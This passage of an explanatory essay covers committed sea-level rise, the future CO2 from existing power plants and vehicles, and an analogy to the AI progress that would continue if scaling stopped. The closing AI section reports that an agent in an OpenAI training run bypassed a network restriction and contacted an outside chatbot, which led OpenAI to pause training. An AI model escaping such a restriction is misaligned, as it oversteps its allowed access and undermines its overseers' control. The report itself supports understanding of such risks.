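Even at 1.5 °C, more than half the sea-level rise comes after the first 2,000 years. The ranges for 1.5 °C are narrow because few studies have examined that level of warming, so they are a poor guide to the actual uncertainty.

Clark and colleagues had found larger totals, between about 25 and 52 metres over 10,000 years. Their lowest-emissions scenario led to about 2 °C of warming and 25 metres of sea-level rise, nearly twice the top of the IPCC's later range for that temperature. Almost all of that rise comes from Antarctica, where the ice-sheet model lost enough ice to raise sea level by up to 24 metres. A rise of this size would flood land where 1.3 billion people lived in 2010.

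The slow decline of CO2 does little to limit these totals. In Clark's simulations, 60 to 70% of the peak warming and nearly all of the sea-level rise remained after 10,000 years.

### What past emissions have committed

Estimates of the sea-level rise "already locked in" depend on whether researchers assume that today's climate continues or that emissions stop. Stokes and colleagues mostly use the first assumption and conclude that present conditions, if sustained, would probably raise the sea by several metres over the coming centuries. If all emissions stopped, the surface would eventually cool, so the rise from past emissions alone should be smaller.

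Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, projected sea level to 2300 with all greenhouse gas emissions set to zero at the start of successive decades. They used MAGICC, the simple climate model that Wigley and others had used for earlier commitment estimates, and phased out aerosol pollution over 45 years to avoid a sudden jump in temperature. The table gives their median projected rise by 2300 relative to the 1995–2014 average.

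| Emissions continue until | Very strong cuts (m) | Roughly current policies (m) | Very high emissions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2030 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 2050 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 2070 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| 2090 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 3.02 |

Emissions up to 2020 commit the world to about 0.3 metres of sea-level rise by 2300, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41 metres. Emissions in the 2020s add 0.07 to 0.10 metres whichever path they follow, but after that the added rise depends much more on the path. Under roughly current policies, emissions between 2020 and 2090 add 0.8 metres, nearly three times the commitment from all emissions up to 2020. Very strong cuts would avoid about 0.6 metres of that.

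The 0.3 metres is probably near the low end of what past emissions will cause. Based on rates measured since the early 2000s, the sea has already risen 8 or 9 centimetres above its 1995–2014 average. That would leave about 20 centimetres for the next 270 years, an average of less than 1 millimetre a year, about a sixth of today's rate. The rate law would give three or four times as much, even if surface warming fell to about 0.8 °C. Part of the difference arises because the rate law ignores how sea-level rise slows as glaciers and the ocean adjust. But Nauels and colleagues report that their model matches the lower end of the IPCC's projections when emissions are low, and that a second sea-level model gave a larger rise under strong emissions cuts.

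The committed rise depends even more on which period's emissions are counted than on the model. Clark and colleagues found that emissions up to 2000, about 470 PgC, had committed the world to roughly 1.7 metres of sea-level rise over 10,000 years, and that another 470 PgC would add about 9 metres, largely from Antarctica. People have emitted roughly 260 PgC since 2000. If the committed rise increases linearly with emissions between these two points, those emissions have added about 5 metres. This estimate is rough because it depends on an Antarctic model that loses ice more readily than the IPCC's ranges imply, and because the loss is more likely to come in steps as particular basins pass their thresholds.

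Sea-level rise will vary between coasts. An ice sheet attracts the surrounding sea by gravity, so when it shrinks, the sea drops nearby and rises more than average far away. Nauels and colleagues calculate that the rise will be about 10% above the global average around Pacific islands and also above average in New York. The land in Oslo is still rising after losing the weight of its ice-age glaciers, and under very strong emissions cuts it would rise faster than the sea.

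### How fast the ice can respond

The speed of the rise matters as much as the total, because sea defences and relocation take decades to plan. Stokes and colleagues cite the IPCC's warning that a rise of 10 to 20 millimetres a year, two to four times the present rate, would be hard to adapt to. The IPCC projected in 2021 that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would together add 4 to 37 centimetres to sea level by 2100 with low emissions, and 12 to 52 centimetres with very high emissions.

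Hansen considers projections like these far too low. In a 2016 paper, *Ice melt, sea level rise and superstorms*, he and his colleagues argued that ice-sheet models respond too slowly. They suggested that ice loss might grow exponentially, because meltwater traps heat below the surface of the polar ocean, where the heat melts more ice. They calculated that if the loss doubled every 10, 20 or 40 years, the sea would rise by several metres in about 50, 100 or 200 years, respectively.

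Satellite measurements can't yet show whether ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica is growing exponentially or linearly. The two ice sheets lost 105 billion tonnes a year in 1992–1996 and 372 billion in 2016–2020, equivalent to doubling every 13 years. If the doubling continued, they would add about 1.5 metres to sea level by 2100. The same figures also fit a steady increase of about 11 billion tonnes a year, which would add only about 0.2 metres. Both ice sheets were close to balance in the early 1990s, and any growth from a very small starting value looks like rapid doubling at first. Stokes and colleagues note that the record is probably too short to separate a long-term acceleration from natural variation.

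The narrower criticism that ice-sheet models respond too weakly has better support. Few of them reproduce the rapid ice losses of recent decades, and from 2007 to 2017 actual losses followed the upper end of the IPCC's 2013 projected range. *The transient sea level response to external forcing in CMIP6 models* reports that Antarctica's modelled contribution to the rate of sea-level rise does not increase with warming, whereas historical estimates give an increase of 0.4 millimetres a year per degree. But for Greenland, the modelled response is twice the historical estimate, though the two are compatible within their uncertainties. The evidence therefore doesn't fit a bias towards weak responses across both ice sheets.

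The projections of fastest sea-level rise rely on the collapse of ice cliffs. When an ice shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff at the grounding line, and a very tall cliff may be too weak to support its own weight. If it collapses and exposes a taller one behind it, the retreat could continue rapidly inland. Robert DeConto and David Pollard included this process in a model partly because it helped explain high sea levels during past warm periods.

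It is doubtful that ice-cliff collapse would happen in practice. Stokes and colleagues, who include DeConto, acknowledge that nobody has found evidence that it is under way, and cite a recent study suggesting that it might not occur this century. The evidence for it from past climates is also weaker if the lower estimates of Last Interglacial sea level are right, because a model would then need less Antarctic ice loss to match them. The IPCC had low confidence in projections that include ice-cliff collapse but did not rule them out.

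Including collapsing ice cliffs in a model can make a large difference to projected sea-level rise. In two models that hold the climate at roughly present conditions, Antarctica continues to lose ice, and the results differ mainly in how fast. DeConto's model, which includes the collapsing cliffs, projects that Antarctica will add 1.34 metres to sea level by 2500. The other projects about a metre, but only by around the year 3000.

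Rising bedrock may also slow the ice loss. As West Antarctica gets lighter, the rock under it rises, making the water at the grounding line shallower. Stokes and colleagues cite simulations in which this reduces ice loss by up to 40% over several centuries when emissions are low. The uplift has little effect this century, and with high emissions the ice retreats faster than the rock can rise.

When warming is strong, projections of sea-level rise depend heavily on the choice of ice-sheet model. One comparison found that Antarctica could add up to 4.4 metres to sea level by 2300 with very high emissions, and an average of 6.9 metres in simulations where ice shelves collapsed. With low emissions, its contribution ranged from lowering sea level by 36 centimetres, because of extra snow, to raising it by 46 centimetres. Cutting emissions therefore reduces both the expected rise and the risk of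 the extreme outcomes that scientists find hardest to predict.

### What later cooling would reduce

*Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement* (Mengel, Nauels and colleagues, 2018) compares sea-level rise under net zero CO2, which keeps the temperature stable, with sea-level rise under net zero greenhouse gases, which slowly lowers it. In its simulations, emissions peak between 2020, which has already passed, and 2035. The table shows the median results for the later peaks.

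| Emissions peak in 2030 or 2035 | Net zero CO2 | Net zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 2000 to 2300 (m) | 1.45–1.64 | 1.05–1.23 |
| Rate of rise in the 2290s (mm a year) | 4.3–4.9 | 1.5–1.9 |

If the temperature stays stable, the sea is still rising about as fast in the 2290s as it is now. Slow cooling reduces the total rise by about 0.4 metres and the final rate by more than half. These totals are much higher than those of Nauels and colleagues, partly because they used a newer version of the sea-level model, which gives a smaller rise when emissions are low.

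Each five-year delay in the peak of emissions added about 0.2 metres to the median rise by 2300, and up to 1 metre to the most pessimistic results. Mengel and colleagues concluded that falling temperatures could undo only a limited part of the rise, even over several centuries. In their simulations, the ocean can contract and glaciers can regrow, but only slightly by 2300. Antarctica can gain significant ice in the most favourable cases, but Greenland keeps losing ice throughout.

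A temporary overshoot therefore has a lasting effect on sea level. JURIST's *‘Every fraction of a degree matters’* (2025), an interview with Chris Stokes, describes a very ambitious scenario in which warming stays above 1.5 °C for 40 years, peaks at about 1.7 °C and falls to around 1.2 °C by 2100. In Mengel's simulations with net zero greenhouse gas emissions, each decade above 1.5 °C adds about 4 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, so a 40-year overshoot would add about 16 centimetres. Stokes doubts that even this scenario would prevent several metres of rise in the long run, because the overshoot could push parts of the ice sheets past their thresholds.

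Stokes and colleagues suggest that the ice sheets would stay roughly in balance at 1 °C of warming or less, similar to the 1980s. They present this as a hypothesis because few researchers have simulated ice sheets in a climate cooler than today's. Returning from 1.37 °C to 1 °C would mean offsetting any further emissions and removing about 800 billion tonnes of CO2 on top of that, equal to 19 years of emissions at the current rate. The ocean could still expand and glaciers still shrink at that temperature. The rate law implies that stopping the rise completely would require returning to about the pre-industrial temperature, which would mean removing roughly 3,000 billion tonnes.

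Removing CO2 would help most if done before large parts of the ice sheets are gone. DeConto, quoted in Polar Journal, says the ice sheets would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to recover even if the planet returned to its pre-industrial temperature. If they lose too much ice, some parts may not recover until the next ice age.

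## Future emissions from power plants, vehicles and factories already built

Existing power stations, vehicles, steelworks and boilers will emit more CO2 over the rest of their working lives. Researchers call this future CO2 "committed emissions", and the amount depends on how long owners keep using the equipment.

### How to count it

Researchers list the equipment in use and its age, then assume how long each type lasts and how hard it runs. For a single power plant, the calculation is:

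CO2 still to come = capacity × load × hours in a year × CO2 per unit of electricity × years left

A plant's load, or capacity factor, is its actual output over a year as a share of its maximum. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a lifetime of 40 years and an average load of 53%, both based on past operation.

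A one-gigawatt coal plant running at a load of 53% generates about 4.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour emits 0.9 kilograms of CO2, the plant emits 4.2 million tonnes a year. If the plant is 11 years old, the average age of China's coal plants in 2018, and runs for another 29 years, it will emit about 121 million tonnes over that time. The table shows how this total changes if the owner runs the plant differently.

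| How the owner runs the plant | CO2 still to come (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 53% load, closes at 40 years | 121 |
| 53% load, closes at 50 years | 163 |
| 53% load, closes at 30 years | 79 |
| 30% load, closes at 40 years | 69 |
| 30% load, closes at 30 years | 45 |

A plant's committed emissions depend as much on its age as on its size. The average American coal plant was almost 40 years old in 2018, so this method assigns it hardly any committed emissions, even if it emits as much each year as the Chinese one.

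### The 2010 estimate

In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews published the first worldwide estimate in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*. They calculated that existing equipment would emit 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. Atmospheric CO2 would stay below 430 ppm, and the planet would warm to about 1.3 °C above its pre-industrial temperature.

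"Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure" (2010) concluded that the sources of the most threatening emissions had yet to be built. People have since built many of them. CO2 is now close to 430 ppm, and human-induced warming has passed 1.3 °C. Fossil emissions would have been falling since 2010 if nobody had built anything new, but they are still near their record high.

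### The 2019 inventory

Tong and colleagues had much better data, including records of individual power plants worldwide and of cement kilns and blast furnaces in China. They found that the equipment in use at the end of 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if it ran the way similar equipment had in the past. At the current transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), that would add about 0.3 °C of warming.

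Electricity accounts for 358 billion tonnes of the total, industry for 162 billion and transport for 64 billion. Industry and road transport emitted about the same amount in 2018, but road transport's future emissions are lower because vehicles last only about a third as long as factories. China has 41% of the total because so much of its equipment is new. India and the United States have about 9% each, and the European Union, which then included the United Kingdom, has 7%.

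The total could be as low as 226 billion tonnes if power plants and factories last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity, or as high as 1,479 billion if they last 60 years and run at 80%. Tong and colleagues think owners would probably not recover their investment at the low end. Within the plausible range, a five-year change in lifetime changes the total by roughly 70 to 100 billion tonnes. Coal plants that had already closed had lasted 36 years on average, but that average leaves out the old plants still running, so 40 years may not be too long an assumption.

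The data are weakest for homes, shops and farms. Lacking better information, the team assumed that their boilers and machines were as old as the power plants in the same region. Changing the assumed lifetime of this equipment to 20 or 60 years alters the total by less than 10%.

Power plants that companies had proposed or begun to build would add 188 billion tonnes of CO2, for a total of 846 billion. The IPCC's remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C was then 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so existing equipment alone would exceed it. Tong and colleagues concluded that meeting the target would require adding no new emitting equipment, and that owners would also have to close plants before they were 25 years old or run them at less than 30% load, unless they captured the CO2 or removed it from the air.

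### Why another 2019 study sounded more hopeful

A few months earlier, Smith, Forster and colleagues (2019), in *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C*, had put the chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 64% if people replaced every fossil-fuelled machine with a clean one at the end of its life. They counted 715 billion tonnes of CO2, slightly more than Tong did, so a lower total does not explain their result. The two studies make different assumptions about the rest of the climate problem.

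| | Tong and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from existing equipment | 658 billion tonnes | 715 billion tonnes |
| CO2 from deforestation | Not counted, but would use up more of the budget | Stops at once |
| Methane and other non-CO2 emissions | Decline but never reach zero, as in the IPCC's budgets | End completely, most of them alongside CO2 |
| Warming per tonne of CO2 | The IPCC's value | A lower value, from the simple model FaIR |
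| Test | Does the CO2 exceed the budget? | Does the simulated temperature pass 1.5 °C? |

The assumptions about other gases are very demanding. Smith and colleagues assume that farmers slaughter all livestock within three years and phase out the remaining emissions from rice and fertiliser by 2100. They wanted to know whether physics and existing machines had already made it impossible to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and did not claim that these steps were practical. Tong's team instead compared emissions from existing machines with a budget that allows for continued farming emissions, so both conclusions can be true.

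Smith and colleagues also tested other lifetimes. If power plants closed after 30 years, the chance of staying below 1.5 °C rose above 67%, and if they closed after 50 years, it was still better than even. The result was more sensitive to aerosols than to these lifetimes. Warming stayed below 1.5 °C in every run of the main scenario with aerosol forcing weaker than −0.6 watts per square metre, but the central estimate for 2025 is −0.96.

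The hopeful result also depended on starting the phase-out at the end of 2018. When Smith and colleagues delayed the start to 2030, a delay that has now mostly happened, median warming rose by a further 0.25 °C and warming passed 1.5 °C in more than half of the runs, even with faster retirement.

### Comparison with today's carbon budget

The equipment in Tong's inventory emitted 32.7 billion tonnes in 2018. If those emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 40 years, they would add up to 654 billion tonnes, almost exactly Tong's total. On that path, roughly 420 billion tonnes would be left to emit at the end of 2026.

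These 420 billion tonnes are nearly three times the 150 billion left for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, a budget that depends on a zero-emissions commitment (ZEC) near zero. They are also about four fifths of the 510 billion tonnes that CSIRO reports for 1.7 °C, and 40% of the 1,035 billion for 2 °C. At the same TCRE, they would add about 0.19 °C to the present warming of 1.37 °C, bringing it to about 1.56 °C. Smith's conclusion that existing infrastructure does not commit the world to 1.5 °C is therefore probably out of date, though a rapid fall in methane could still change that.

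The estimate of 420 billion tonnes leaves out everything built since 2018, so the true figure is probably higher. It would be lower if owners have closed many older plants early or run them less than expected.

Other researchers count the carbon where it leaves the ground. In *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, Trout, Muttitt and colleagues made the first such inventory of oil fields, gas fields and coal mines that were operating or under construction. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, a paper about a proposed English coal mine, cites an estimate of 936 billion tonnes of CO2 from reserves that companies have already committed to extract, nearly half of it from coal. This estimate can't be added to the total for power plants and vehicles, because much of it is the same carbon, counted where it is extracted instead of where it is burned.

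### What it would cost to break the commitment

An owner can close a plant early, run it less or fit equipment that captures its CO2. Tong and colleagues describe widespread carbon capture as tremendously expensive, so the main alternatives are closing plants early and running them less.

They valued the world's emitting equipment at about $22 trillion, after allowing for wear. Power plants and industry make up less than a quarter of that value but more than three quarters of the committed emissions. This works out at roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of future CO2 for power plants and industry, compared with around $230 for transport. At $10 a tonne, closing the example coal plant today would mean writing off about $1.2 billion. Replacing its electricity would add to the cost, so closing a plant early is cheap only where clean power is cheap.

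*Committed emissions from existing and planned power plants and asset stranding* (2018) estimated how much early closure the Paris targets would require. Power plants then in operation would emit about 300 billion tonnes, while scenarios that limit warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C allowed them about 240 billion on average. Owners would have to close plants early enough to avoid about a fifth of the expected emissions, and more if they also built the planned plants.

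Europe has the clearest record of closures. According to Carbon Brief's *China and India account for 87% of new coal power capacity* (2025), the European Union closed 2.7 gigawatts of coal power in 2023 and another 2.5 in the first half of 2025, with 11 more due to close by the end of that year. Carbon prices, pollution limits and support for clean energy contributed. Closures had stalled for two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when governments feared a gas shortage, so planned retirements can also be delayed.

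But Europe's coal plants were already 33 years old on average in 2018. Many of those closing now are near the end of the 40-year lifetime the inventories assume, so closing them does little to reduce committed emissions. These closures also provide little evidence of whether owners in China and India will take the harder step of closing plants that are 15 or 20 years old.

There is better evidence that plants can run less. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported in *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation* that the world's coal capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025 while coal generation fell by 0.6%. The average coal plant therefore ran about 4% less than the year before. The gap was widest in China and India, where new wind and solar power met almost all the growth in demand. In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues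 (2026) found that power sector emissions fell by 0.9% that year, even though total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7%. One year of lower output does not establish a trend, and idle plants can restart if demand jumps.

### New plants

Each new plant also adds to the commitment, which rose by 9% a year between 2002 and 2014, mostly because of China's industrial boom, and more slowly after that. Companies added nearly 100 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, the most in ten years, according to Global Energy Monitor figures reported in *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026). If those plants ran at an average of 53% of capacity for 40 years, they would emit about 17 billion tonnes of CO2, more than a tenth of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C. At 30% of capacity, they would emit a little under 10 billion tonnes.

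Proposed plants are a much weaker commitment than existing ones. Two studies using 2016 data estimated that proposed coal plants would emit 150 billion and 210 billion tonnes. Two years later, Tong and colleagues put the figure at about 100 billion because companies had cancelled so many projects. Of the coal plants planned or under construction in 2015, developers cancelled 55% and completed a third, according to Carbon Brief's *Nearly 60 countries have 'dramatically' cut plans to build coal plants*.

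In Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*, Christine Shearer of Global Energy Monitor says that about two thirds of the coal capacity proposed in China since 2014 is operating or still planned. Elsewhere, about two thirds of proposed capacity never reaches construction.

### The inertia of economies and of the climate

In a 2013 article, Damon Matthews and Susan Solomon concluded that most of the near-term warming that is hard to avoid comes from the inertia of economies, not of the climate. Later estimates support this for CO2. The central estimate of the temperature change over the next 50 years from past CO2 emissions alone is near zero, while existing equipment would add about 0.2 °C if it ran to the end of its normal life. The uncertainty in ZEC is also about 0.2 °C, so the comparison holds for the central estimates but not for every possible value.

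Aerosols complicate the argument because they now mask roughly 0.4 °C of warming worldwide, which is more than the warming still to come from existing equipment. But Smith and colleagues found no sudden jump in temperature when the equipment and its pollution disappeared over several decades.

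## What would continue if AI scaling stopped

Progress in AI also depends on inputs that people keep supplying, and these build up stocks that would remain if the inputs stopped. If developers stopped scaling up, some risks would fade, but others come from existing models. The comparison with committed warming is an analogy, not an established method in AI research, which has no standard measure of "committed" capability. The nearest term is "overhang", which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as how much leading developers could quickly improve their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more computing power.

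### Inputs and stocks

The main inputs are training compute (the calculations used to train a model), research effort and money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025. Outside investors fund most of the companies' spending, so the money could run out even if customers kept paying.

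| Stock | What people could still do with it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run the model, or adapt it cheaply | Deleting every copy |
| Installed chips | Run models, and train new ones if the stop ends | Wear and failure |
| Published methods | Train an equally good model with less compute | Almost nothing |

Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to disrupt jobs, outpace institutions and leave less time to build safeguards. These problems come from the speed of progress, so they depend on continued inputs. Misuse of a model that people have already downloaded depends instead on the capability already reached, so it can continue after capabilities stop improving, just as sea levels can keep rising after temperatures stop rising.

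A forecast that extends today's AI trend assumes that all the inputs keep growing, so treating its result as locked in would repeat the fixed-concentration error.

### If training compute stayed fixed

Suppose no training run could use more compute than today's largest, while research and everyday use continued. Models would still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, it falls by a factor of 9 to 36 in two years. A developer at the limit could then train a model that would have needed 9 to 36 times as much compute when the limit began. A model as good as today's best would need only a ninth to a thirty-sixth of the compute, so many more groups could afford to train one.

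The factor of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and the factor of 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Ho and colleagues used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, where each generation was trained with one set of methods. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms.

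On their scale, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, and they would still improve by about 0.3 units a year if compute were fixed. Freezing compute would therefore slow progress by a little under half. Over a two-year freeze, the best models would improve by about 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

These estimates are very uncertain. The yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation Ho and colleagues used, so two years at fixed compute could bring no gain or as much gain as using 2,500 times more compute. The highest values come from Llama 3.1, which they trusted less than the other two generations but had no strong reason to exclude.

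### Whether the gains depend on scale

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most of the newer methods saved little compute, less than a factor of ten altogether.

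The main exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which current language models are based. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and more than 350 at 2023 levels. The saving grew because training runs got larger rather than because of new ideas. The researchers attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better balance between model size and training data. That balance also matters more in larger runs.

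Under a freeze, these savings would remain at today's scale but stop growing. Researchers might also miss the next important method because it could look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The 2024 paper fitted statistical models to past results and found almost no sign of this kind of scale dependence. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. Under a long freeze, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute.

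### What the freeze covers

The effect of a freeze also depends on whether it covers experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. A limit on the size of final runs would leave most of that research untouched.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. It measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

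If compute for experiments also stopped growing, their equation implies that algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain twice as hard, efficiency would grow three- to fivefold in two years instead of 9- to 36-fold.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) projects a milder slowdown, because developers short of compute would invest more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues make the important assumption that AI systems could not do enough research themselves to make up for the missing compute.

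### If all the inputs ended

If training, research and investment all stopped, and people could only run existing models on existing chips, the most capable models would stay roughly as they are. Users would still find better ways to apply them.

Many of these models are already beyond their developers' control because the developers published the weights for anyone to download. In a May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of 7 points, or three months.

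In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Capabilities close to those of the leading closed model had therefore become freely available within about eight months. A complete stop would not make them unavailable again, and someone could still publish or steal the weights of the most advanced closed models.

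### Whether AI could keep improving itself

AI systems already help with AI research, so progress might continue without more human effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it speeds up even though outside inputs such as staff and training compute stay level. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each pass round this loop more than reproduces the gain that started it:

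return to research × research gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. That would be a gain of 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which is at most about 4% per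 point.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The tenfold figure is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list for all stages of training. If both it and the fourfold productivity gain were right, the loop would already be strong enough. The evidence suggests that it is not, but how far it falls short is uncertain.

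Below the threshold, progress slows but does not stop. But the calculation assumes that human researchers keep working, so it resembles the constant-concentration case more than the zero-emissions case. If those researchers all stopped, progress would continue only if AI systems could do every essential part of the research. One test suggests that AI systems run out of ideas quickly. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found improvements at little cost at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

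### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Existing models remained in use, and on 3 September the company began releasing a new one, GPT-6 Astra.

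The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end.

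Neither pause reduced OpenAI's stock of weights, chips and methods, and the company could restart as soon as it chose to. The August pause was also too short to show what a freeze would do. If efficiency grows 3 to 6 times a year, two weeks of continued research would improve it by only 4 to 7%.

A long freeze could end more abruptly. AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit both ends suddenly or is evaded, and leaves progress able to largely catch up with where it would have been. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued during a two-year freeze, developers would have about 11 times as much capacity when it ended, as well as better algorithms. The result would resemble termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if large-scale solar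 geoengineering stopped suddenly. Limiting chip production as well would reduce the jump in capacity.

### Where the comparison fails

Carbon sinks keep absorbing CO2 after emissions stop, but no similar process removes copies of a model's weights. Chips wear out, but a model can move to other chips, and a file that thousands of people have downloaded does not disappear on its own. Better defences can make an old model less dangerous, for example when software companies fix the security flaws it can find. But that takes deliberate work, so it is more like people removing CO2 from the air than natural sinks absorbing it.

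The other difference is that AI systems may take over research that people stop doing. The closest climate parallel is thawing permafrost, but the feedback in AI could strengthen much faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the research gain per ECI point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

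If AI systems could do all AI research themselves, ending human research and investment would not stop progress. People would also have to stop running the models for research, or limit the chips available to them. Fixed compute might still slow their progress if the best new methods work only in larger training runs.
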